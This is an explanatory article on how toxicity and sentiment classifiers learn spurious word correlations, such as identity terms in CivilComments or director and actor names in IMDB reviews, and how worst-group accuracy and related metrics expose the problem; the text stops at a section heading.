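# Spurious word correlations in toxicity and sentiment classifiers: what worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and IMDB shows about debiasing methods

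## How classifiers come to rely on the wrong words, and why average accuracy hides it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A toxicity classifier sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, so that a website can hide or review the abusive ones. A sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Developers train a classifier on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output fits those labels as closely as possible.

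"Fits" has an exact meaning here. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the N training examples:

(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label and f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output. The loss is a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Every example has the same weight, and the formula does not depend on why a word goes with a label.

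In an invented collection of 1,000 comments, 140 are toxic. One hundred comments contain an identity term, meaning a word that names a demographic group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". Forty of those are toxic, compared with 100 of the other 900. A classifier that ignores the text can do no better than give every comment a 14% chance of being toxic, for an average loss of 0.405 (in natural logarithms). If it checks only for an identity term, it can give 40% to comments with a term and 11% to comments without, which lowers the average loss to 0.381. The word "gay" does not make a comment abusive, but training only lowers the loss, and using identity terms does that.

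A real classifier can also use the rest of the comment, but it may still rely on the identity term even when the comment contains insults. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial problem in which one feature gives the label without error, while a second feature, ten times larger in scale, agrees with the label 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear classifier got all of them right, yet it scored below 40% on test data in which the second feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. When some line separates the two classes perfectly, standard training moves toward the solution with the smallest weights that still clears a fixed margin on every example. This favors the larger-scale feature because it needs only a small weight, and the classifier handles the few examples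 that contradict it by memorizing their random noise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a small neural network. The true rule depends on two inputs in combination, but a third, easier input usually predicts the correct label on its own. The network learns the easy input first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples by a wide margin, so those examples have little effect on further training and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the easy input predicts the correct label and zero where it doesn't. The proof requires a correlation so strong that the data contain almost no exceptions. Preliminary evidence suggests that with weaker correlations the network does eventually learn the true rule, while retaining the easy input. Online comments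 are surely closer to this weaker case, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why classifiers rely on spurious words than for predicting how much they do.

### Identity terms and film directors

Concern about such words in toxicity detection goes back to *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit. They had trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and noticed that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. This happened because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as a random comment. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic; if the training data had the same share, well over half of the training comments containing "gay"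 were toxic. "Queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "muslim" twice. Other identity terms showed little or no difference. "White" appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments, and "feminist" in 0.05% of both.

Such a link can enter the data in several ways. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the paper that introduced the CivilComments data, mentions the make-up of a site's users, the labellers' prejudices, and the choice of which comments to label.

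A more innocent example comes from film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on single sentences from reviews. The classifier gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds the weights up. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, as they should, but so did "spielberg", because critics tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, got a larger negative weight than "failure". If Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier will score a negative review of it too positively whenever the review mentions his name.

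Both cases fit one definition, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, state for a label y and an attribute a, where an attribute is any property of the text, such as containing a given word. The two are correlated when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the invented collection the probability of "toxic" is 14% overall and 40% given an identity term. The inequality also holds for "positive" and "wonderful", though, and nobody wants a sentiment classifier to ignore "wonderful". What makes a correlation *spurious* is a further judgment: the attribute does not define the task, and its link to the label may fail elsewhere. Wang and Culotta put the matter as a question about a single word. All else being equal, would one expect this word to be a determining factor in the label? They had people answer it. The mathematics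 finds the correlation, and a human being decides whether it is the wrong kind.

A model also may not use a correlation that exists in its data. For debiasing, a shortcut word is one that the trained model relies on because of a spurious correlation, and word counts cannot establish that. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for this reliance directly with counterfactual edits, which are copies of a text with one feature removed and the meaning kept. They measured how much each edit changed the model's prediction. In a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a particular label were ten times higher when one feature was present, but neither of the two language models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, used that feature.

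On IMDB film reviews, removing the eight strongly predictive features that could be tested changed BERT's output by less than one percentage point on average. This result comes from a single training run, and the edits preserved the sentiment, so BERT could still use the remaining praise or criticism. By contrast, on CivilComments, removing each of the ten mined features, six of them built on identity terms, changed the predictions of both models.

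### Scoring each group separately

To see where a classifier fails, researchers cut the test data into groups. A group is the set of test examples that share a label and an attribute. With two labels and one yes-or-no attribute there are four groups, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the same construction for any number of labels and attributes. Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 test comments with the same make-up as the invented collection, and gets these results:

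| Group | Comments | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity term | 800 | 98% | 784 |
| Toxic, no identity term | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Non-toxic, identity term | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Toxic, identity term | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| All | 1,000 | 93.2% | 932 |

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right, here 93.2%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four group figures, each counted equally however many comments stand behind it: 80.75%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, or formally

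min over groups g of P(prediction = Y | g),

which is 50%. For harmless comments that mention a demographic group, this classifier is no better than a coin toss.

A minority group is one in which the spurious correlation points to the wrong label, regardless of the group's size. Harmless comments with an identity term are a minority group, and so are toxic comments without one, since the absence of a term suggests "non-toxic". The classifier scores lowest on these two groups. Toxic comments with an identity term are the smallest group in the table, but they are not a minority group because the term points to the right label, and the classifier does well on them.

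These errors barely affect average accuracy, because harmless comments with an identity term are only 6% of the data. If the classifier misclassified every one of them, its average accuracy would still be 90.2%. A second classifier could score 90% on that group and 95% on harmless comments without a term, and match the first on the other two groups. It would classify 24 more harmless comments correctly among those with a term and 24 fewer among those without one, so its average would also be 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy would be higher, at 80%.

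Gaps of this size occur in practice. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on CivilComments in the standard way, and its accuracy was 92.59% on average but 58.97% on the worst group. Each group pairs a label with one of eight demographic identities. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a CivilComments classifier that is right on only 44.0% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026), a smaller relative of BERT had an overall error rate of just 5.35%, but its error rate was about 20 points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no group.

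The problem persists with newer and larger language models. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The probes that best recovered toxicity rated harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. When the training data no longer tied identity to toxicity, the net shift in scores was small, which suggests that much of the problem came from the probes' training data.

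Systems with similar average accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked general-purpose language models to act as moderators on a test set split about evenly between harmful and harmless items. Gemma-2-9B was 82.7% accurate and gpt-4.1-mini was 84.7% accurate, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed under 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the harmless items and missed 25% of the harmful ones. Some of the models flagged a harmless self-disclosure, much as the Wikipedia classifiers once had. But one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of all harmless content, so its mistake is weak evidence that it was reacting to any particular word.

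### Why a random test set does not help

Machine learning classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the data that was held out of training. This catches a classifier that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlations in both parts. If 40% of training comments with an identity term are toxic, then so are about 40% of the test comments with one, and relying on the term helps the classifier as much in the test as it did in training.

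In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A standard network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance accuracy when the shapes changed places, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels would each have solved the original test, so no score on that test could show which rule the network had learned.

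Dixon and colleagues also found, using real comments, that a random test set can miss a large change in a classifier. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data to make up for a shortage of non-toxic text containing certain identity terms. On a random test set, the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after. They also tested both classifiers on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". On these, the summed gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages produced no such improvement.

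Accuracy on the training data can be even more misleading. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. It reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training data, but on the test set its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

A random test set includes examples where the word correlation fails, but average accuracy hides the errors on them. Measuring accuracy separately for each group exposes those errors. This requires group labels, which record the group each example belongs to, and enough examples in each group. With 60 comments in a group, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of more than six points, so small differences between two classifiers' worst-group accuracies may be noise.

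Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some train directly for performance on the worst group. Others hold that it is enough to balance the data before training, so that the misleading correlation is weak or absent. A third group finds the shortcut words and neutralizes their influence on the prediction, but others object that a name like Seagal's may be slight but real evidence about a film, and that a good method should keep the genuine part of a word's effect.

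## How CivilComments is divided into groups and scored

Readers of about 50 English-language news sites wrote the comments in CivilComments between 2015 and 2017, using a commenting plugin called Civil Comments. The plugin shut down in 2017 and left its public comments in an open archive, according to TensorFlow's dataset page. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Wikipedia classifiers, then had people label the comments for toxicity and for mentions of demographic groups, and released the result for a public machine-learning competition on Kaggle. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the labels and proposes several measures of bias to go with them.

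### From raters' answers to yes-or-no labels

Raters judged about 1.8 million comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. They chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and saw each comment without the one it replied to. The published value is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic. According to the data card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the contest counted a comment as toxic if that fraction was at least 0.5. This cut-off discards much of the information about how far raters agreed, since a comment that half of them found toxic gets the same label as one that all of them found toxic, and a comment that 40% found toxic is labelled non-toxic.

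About 450,000 of the comments also have identity labels. Raters chose from fixed lists which genders, races and ethnicities, or other identities a comment refers to. The released data cover 24 identities in five categories: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Because people assigned the labels, they also cover comments that a search for identity terms would miss, and Borkan and colleagues give "same-sex marriage" as an example. A group in CivilComments is therefore a set of comments about certain people, whether or not a particular word appears in them.

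The labels describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) mistakenly describes them as the demographics of the comments' authors, although the archive doesn't include user IDs.

Mentions of identity are correlated with toxicity in these data. Of all 1.8 million comments, 8.0% are toxic, but the share is 13.7% among comments that mention women, 15.0% among those that mention men and 28.4% among those that mention gay or lesbian people. Jigsaw used models trained on earlier labels to select some comments for identity labelling, so that raters would often see comments that mention identities. Comments about demographic groups are therefore probably more common in the identity-labelled part than on the news sites.

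### The WILDS protocol

Most later debiasing papers build on the version in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing classifiers on data that differ from their training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) kept the 448,000 comments with identity labels and left out roughly 1.5 million that had only toxicity labels. They then randomly assigned each article, with all its comments, to training, validation or testing, so a classifier can't benefit from having seen other comments in the same thread. This gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

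A majority vote turns both the toxicity and identity labels into yes or no. Koh and colleagues report that at least ten people rated each comment for toxicity, but the first record in the full Jigsaw release, which has no identity labels, lists only four raters.

The 24 identities are reduced to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original labels, including bisexual and transgender, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and a residual category. Merging makes the groups large enough to measure. Psychiatric illness, which the Kaggle contest had scored, was left out because too few comments mentioned it and accuracy on those comments seemed higher than on the other groups. Comments that mention only Asian or Latino people, or only a disability, are still in the data but belong to none of the scored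 groups.

Each of the eight identities defines two groups, toxic comments that mention it and non-toxic comments that mention it. The classifier labels every test comment from its text alone, and its worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups.

Accuracy on toxic comments is the share that the classifier flags (sensitivity), and accuracy on non-toxic comments is the share that it does not flag (specificity). If there were only eight groups, one per identity, each group's accuracy would combine both kinds of error. A classifier could then flag many harmless comments about Muslims and miss many toxic comments about Christians, yet have the same accuracy on both identities.

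### What the overlap means

The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. In one training comment, the writer asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing. A non-toxic test comment that mentions both identities belongs to the non-toxic Black group and the non-toxic LGBTQ group, so a classifier that flags it as toxic loses accuracy in each. The 16 group accuracies are therefore not independent, and those for identities that people often mention together will tend to rise and fall together.

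Many comments belong to no group because they mention none of the eight identities. The training set has 160,917 such comments, or 60% of the total, based on the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Such comments in the test set affect average accuracy but not the WILDS worst-group score. A minority of them are toxic, and a classifier could miss all of these toxic comments without changing that score.

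No group consists only of comments that mention more than one identity. A classifier could do reasonably well on comments about Black people and on comments about LGBTQ people while failing on comments about both. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, but such combinations are too rare in the data for reliable estimates, especially among toxic comments.

Overlap also complicates training, because many debiasing methods require every example to belong to exactly one group. Eight yes-or-no identities and a yes-or-no label give 2⁹ = 512 non-overlapping combinations. Koh and colleagues trained one model on all 512 and found that it performed much like models trained on two or four groups. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) rejects training on every combination as inefficient, but still uses the lowest of the 16 accuracies to choose and score its models.

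### The first baselines

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that is tiny by today's standards, five times with different random seeds. Standard training, the baseline, gave an average accuracy of 92.2% on the test set and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Across the five runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy.

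High average accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier detects toxicity, because 88.7% of comments in the training data are non-toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right on about that share of comments, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would misclassify every toxic comment.

After standard training, toxic comments that mention other religions were one of the groups the classifier handled poorly. It correctly labeled only 57.4% of them. They are not a minority group, because comments that mention other religions are toxic more often than comments that mention nobody. The classifier was less accurate on toxic comments overall than on non-toxic ones, as one would expect when only 11% of the training comments are toxic. Giving the two labels equal weight in training was enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. The 56.0% is therefore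 poor evidence of how often standard training flags harmless comments because of whom they mention.

The paper's accuracies for each identity come from another model, which was trained to do equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments. Its average accuracy was 90.2% and its worst-group accuracy was 69.1%. The table below lists the accuracy for each identity and the size of each test group, ordered by the share of comments that are toxic.

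| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy on them | Toxic comments | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% |
| Female | 13.8% | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% |
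| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% |
| White | 28.2% | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% |
| Black | 31.5% | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% |

The classifier was less accurate on harmless comments that mention identities with a larger share of toxic comments; only "male" and "other religions" don't fit this order. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention Black people. It also caught a larger share of the toxic comments that mention Black people than of those that mention Christians. A classifier that had learned how often each identity appears in toxic comments would behave this way.

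A classifier might do poorly on harmless comments that mention an identity even if it has not learned to link that identity with toxicity. Where abuse is common, harmless comments may discuss or quote it, and some may be hard even for people to judge. Koh and colleagues similarly note that raters may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others, and that equal accuracy across groups would not necessarily mean equal treatment. They could not train a separate model on each identity to measure the achievable accuracy, because some identities appear in too few comments. Those that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

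Small groups also make the lowest accuracy harder to measure precisely. With 520 toxic comments on other religions, an accuracy of 57.4% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with about 0.3 points for harmless comments that mention men. Koh and colleagues had already tripled the size of the contest's test set for this reason. The original set had perhaps 170 toxic comments on other religions, which would have made the standard error nearly four points.

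### What Borkan and colleagues measured instead

Most classifiers give each comment a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Every accuracy reported so far depends on that choice. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless comments but misses more abuse, so it can change worst-group accuracy even though the classifier stays the same.

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on a threshold. They started from the AUC, the measure that Dixon and colleagues had used on a random test set. For a given identity, they divided the test comments into a subgroup, which mentions it, and a background, which does not. In their names "positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic:

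- Subgroup AUC is the probability that a toxic comment in the subgroup outscores a non-toxic comment in the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic comment in the background outscores a non-toxic comment in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic comment in the subgroup outscores a non-toxic comment in the background.

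A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments mentioning the identity tend to score as high as toxic comments that don't mention it, so the classifier is likely to flag the harmless ones by mistake. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments mentioning the identity tend to score as low as harmless comments that don't mention it, so the classifier is likely to miss the toxic ones. A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments when both mention the identity.

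Borkan and colleagues tried the measures on simulated scores, where they knew what was wrong:

| Fault in the simulated scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scores slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Subgroup scores much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Subgroup scores much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments mixed up within the subgroup | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

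Accuracy at one threshold doesn't show whether a classifier scores a subgroup's comments slightly too high or much too high. If the scores are slightly too high, a badly placed threshold may flag many harmless comments about the identity, but a better threshold would classify almost everything correctly. If they are much too high, no single threshold works for both the subgroup and the background. Either fault can cause low accuracy on harmless comments, but BPSN AUC is 0.99 in the milder case and 0.76 in the more serious one.

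Borkan and colleagues also used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, with a later version that Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias. They tested both on the template sentences that Dixon and colleagues had built around identity terms. For "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It separated abusive sentences containing the word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than an abusive sentence without it more often than not. In the later version, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

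The AUCs were lower on the real comments than on the templates, and they varied more between identities. The later version did better on most identities in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most training data, but the two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths.

AUCs miss a consistent difference in scores that is too small to put comments in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. For non-toxic comments it is

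1/2 − P(a background comment outscores a subgroup comment),

so zero means that neither tends to score higher. In the later version of Perspective, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 but a gap of 0.32. A harmless sentence with "black" got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence without it 82% of the time, although it practically never outscored an abusive one. Whether this matters depends on the use. A site that removes comments above a well-chosen threshold might see no harm, while one that ranks comments by score would push the harmless ones about Black people down the page.

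The Kaggle contest combined such AUCs into a single number by taking a power mean over nine identities, as *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) explains. The contest raised each identity's AUC to a power p, averaged the results, and took the p-th root. A negative p gives the most weight to the identities with the lowest AUCs. According to the same paper, BPSN AUC is a stronger measure than subgroup AUC when the aim is to reduce false alarms about particular identities.

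Koh and colleagues replaced the contest's formula with worst-group accuracy for simplicity, after discussing the change with the data's creators. They also objected that subgroup AUC can mislead, because it assumes that a site can set a different threshold for each identity. That is true of subgroup AUC, but BPSN and BNSP AUC compare comments inside the subgroup with comments outside it, and would expose this problem. Worst-group accuracy describes actual decisions and is much easier to explain. But it gives missed abuse and false alarms equal weight, as Koh and colleagues point out, and a low score may be partly due to the threshold.

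### Other ways to form the groups

Not every paper that reports a worst-group accuracy on CivilComments uses the 16 groups. The sizes below are for the training data.

| Grouping | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identities by label (WILDS) | 269,038 | 16, overlapping | 1,003 |
| Any of the eight identities or none, by label | 269,038 | 4 | 12,731 |
| One identity (Black) or not, by label | 269,038 | 4 | about 3,100 (estimated from the test set) |
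| Only comments that mention an identity | 148,304 | 16 | 1,003 |

The group of 1,003 is almost certainly toxic comments on other religions, which is also the smallest group in the test set. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) reports that the smallest group makes up 0.37% of the data, while *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 training methods, reports 0.7%. Both percentages fit a group of 1,003 comments, out of a total of 269,038 for the first and 148,304 for the second.

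The coarse version, with four groups, asks only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. Idrissi and colleagues give the training counts:

| | Mentions an identity | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |

Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity count as a minority group, even though they make up a third of the training data. Toxic comments that don't mention an identity are the smallest of the four groups, and they are scored under this grouping but not under the one in WILDS.

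Scoring with four groups hides differences between identities. In the WILDS results above, the lowest accuracy was 69.2%, on toxic comments about Christians. Weighting the accuracies by group size, and counting a comment once for each identity it mentions, gives about 86% for all harmless comments that mention an identity and about 75% for all toxic ones. The same predictions would score about 75% with four groups, provided the classifier did at least as well on comments that mention no identity. If it had flagged every harmless comment about Black people, its score with 16 groups would drop to zero. Its score with four groups would stay at about 75%, because accuracy on harmless comments that mention an identity would fall only from about 86% to 82%.

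Some researchers define groups using a single identity. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on harmless comments was lowest for those that mention Black people, so they trained several models on four groups defined by the label and whether a comment mentions Black people. Accuracy rose slightly on the two groups that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. The models scored between 65.6% and 70.0% on the full set of 16 groups, compared with about 69% from balancing the labels alone. Testing on only the four training groups would have hidden the losses, because comments about other identities would have been counted with all the others that don't mention Black people. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* also uses a single identity, dividing comments by whether they mention women, but it uses the groups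 to explain how two sets of comments differ and does not score a classifier on them.

The last version in the table drops comments that mention none of the eight identities. *Change is Hard* lists 148,304 examples for training, 24,278 for validation and 71,854 for testing, and describes them as the standard WILDS splits. But the counts from Idrissi and colleagues leave only 108,121 different training comments that mention an identity, and 71,854 is exactly the sum of the 16 overlapping test groups in WILDS. Evidently each comment appears once for every identity it mentions, about 1.4 times on average. A comment that mentions three identities therefore has three times the weight of a comment that mentions one, both in training and in average accuracy.

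With comments that mention no identity removed, the classifier gains nothing by treating any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. It can still exploit differences between identities, because the share of toxic comments ranges from about 9% of those mentioning Christians to 32% of those mentioning Black people. *Change is Hard* lists this version under uneven group sizes and uneven labels, not under spurious correlations.

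Average accuracy also changes. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists this version and the four-group one as separate datasets. It reports 85.4% for standard training on this version, compared with 92.2% in WILDS. The two figures come from different models, BERT and DistilBERT, but most of the gap comes from the different shares of non-toxic comments. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 82.1% of the 71,854 test examples in this version and on about 88.7% of the comments in WILDS, and standard training beats it by a little over three points in both. Differences of this kind are one reason published scores for the same method disagree.

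## How IMDB reviews are turned into a test of spurious correlations

IMDB is a website where people score films from 1 to 10 and write reviews. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDB dataset. Stanford hosts the data, which includes 50,000 labelled reviews, split evenly between training and testing, and additional unlabelled reviews.

The labels come from the reviewers' own scores, so nobody had to read the reviews to assign them. According to Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews*, a score of 4 or less counts as negative and a score of 7 or more as positive, and the dataset leaves out reviews with scores in between. It includes at most 30 reviews of any one film. Half of the labelled reviews are positive, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, compared with about 89% on CivilComments.

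The dataset's documentation, which Hugging Face reproduces, mentions a file with an expected rating for every word in the vocabulary. These ratings show whether a word tends to appear in good or bad reviews, but not whether that correlation is spurious.

IMDB has no counterpart to the identity labels in CivilComments, and no official groups. Researchers choose a feature for each study, divide the reviews by it and measure the classifier's accuracy on each group. Worst-group accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if the groups were built the same way.

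### Words that people judged spurious

Papers use the name "IMDB" for different datasets. Wang and Culotta use it for 10,662 single sentences from film reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2005, six years before Maas and colleagues released their dataset. Among the words with the largest weights in Wang and Culotta's classifier, two people marked 174 as genuine and 90 as spurious, including "spielberg", "culture", "russian" and "cinema".

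The spurious words define two groups. The majority group contains sentences whose spurious word is associated with the correct label, such as a positive sentence with the phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg". The minority group contains those whose spurious word is associated with the wrong label, such as a negative sentence about a Spielberg film or a positive one about a Steven Seagal film. Sentences without spurious words belong to neither group.

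Wang and Culotta drew the same number of sentences for each word to keep common words from dominating the score. But each group still pools many words, so a classifier could fail badly on one of them without changing the group's score much. Minority examples are also scarce. Some spurious positive words appear in 20 positive texts and only a few negative ones. The reported measure for film sentences is AUC, so this version of the test doesn't yield a worst-group accuracy.

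### Ratings written into the review

Reviewers often repeat their score in the text. Since the score determines the label, an "8/10" that states the reviewer's own verdict is almost enough to predict the label. The number can also mislead, for instance when it refers to someone else's opinion.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, built their groups from such ratings. They kept only reviews that contain a high rating ("7/", "8/" or "9/") or a low one ("2/", "3/" or "4/"), then replaced the high ratings with the word "Treated" and deleted the low ones. The presence or absence of "Treated" predicts the sentiment with 90% accuracy. After balancing the labels, they had 1,354 reviews for training and 1,328 for testing.

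Label and marker together give four groups. The examples below are invented, and show the reviews before the replacement:

| Group | Example | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, no marker | "3/10. I want my evening back." | 521 |
| Negative, marker | "How did this get 8/10? I walked out." | 63 |
| Positive, no marker | "Ignore the critic who gave it 3/10. I loved it." | 77 |
| Positive, marker | "Funny and sad, a solid 8/10." | 507 |

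The group sizes are inferred from the published accuracies, which are averages of three runs and match these sizes to the last decimal. The sizes add up to 1,168 reviews, but the test set is listed as having 1,328, so some reviews were apparently not scored. The two middle groups are the minority groups, and they are so small that a single review in the group of 63 changes its accuracy by 1.6 points.

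Searching for a digit and a slash is also crude. Taken literally, the search would treat a mention of 9/11 as a high rating. It also skips "1/10" and "10/10", even though these are the clearest ratings.

### Actors' names

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as the shortcut because names look natural in a review and their link to the label can be controlled. They turned IMDB reviews into templates with a slot for the name, then filled the slots from pairs of actors so that one actor was associated with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. They call the resulting dataset ActorCorr.

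Suppose Actor A appears mostly in positive reviews and Actor B mostly in negative ones. "Actor A sleepwalks through this dull thriller" is then a minority example, and so is a rave review of a film with Actor B. The two names and two labels again give four groups. Swapping A for B in the same templated review is a more direct test than comparing groups, because if the prediction changes, the name must be the cause. Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the names appeared in training and how consistently each appeared with one label.

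*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* then examines which parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, process the actor's name. GPT-2 reads text from left to right, and its attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current word. The paper identifies particular heads that focus on the name and push the model toward a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the effect of the shortcut.

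This finding is more specific than a low score on a minority group. A low score could also come from a classifier that combines the name with all the other evidence but gives the name too much weight. GPT-2 made part of the decision before much of the evidence had arrived. An experiment on GPT-2 can't show whether today's far larger models have similar heads.

### Tokens that the experimenter injects

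An experimenter can also insert a word that has nothing to do with films. For example, they could put "Treated" in front of 900 of 1,000 positive reviews and 100 of 1,000 negative ones. This gives two majority groups of 900 and two minority groups of 100. One minority example might read "Treated The jokes are stale and the ending makes no sense." A good classifier clearly should ignore the marker, since it has no bearing on the sentiment.

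It is also possible to inject a marker that does have a bearing on the label, and to decide exactly how much. Bansal and Sharma did this with CivilComments. They put "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of each comment and then drew a new label, which was "toxic" with probability

(1 − τ)Y + τT,

where Y is 1 if the comment was originally toxic, T is 1 if the marker is "Treated", and τ is a number between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, half of the harmless comments marked "Treated" become toxic, and half of the toxic comments marked "Untreated" become harmless. The other comments keep their labels. Changing the marker from "Untreated" to "Treated" thus raises the probability of "toxic" by exactly τ.

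They also made the marker depend on the content of the comment, except in a small share of cases (1%, 5% or 10%). The marker's correlation with the label is therefore partly real and partly spurious. Because the marker's true effect, τ, is known, unlike that of a real word such as "Spielberg", one can check whether a classifier has learned too large an effect.

### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

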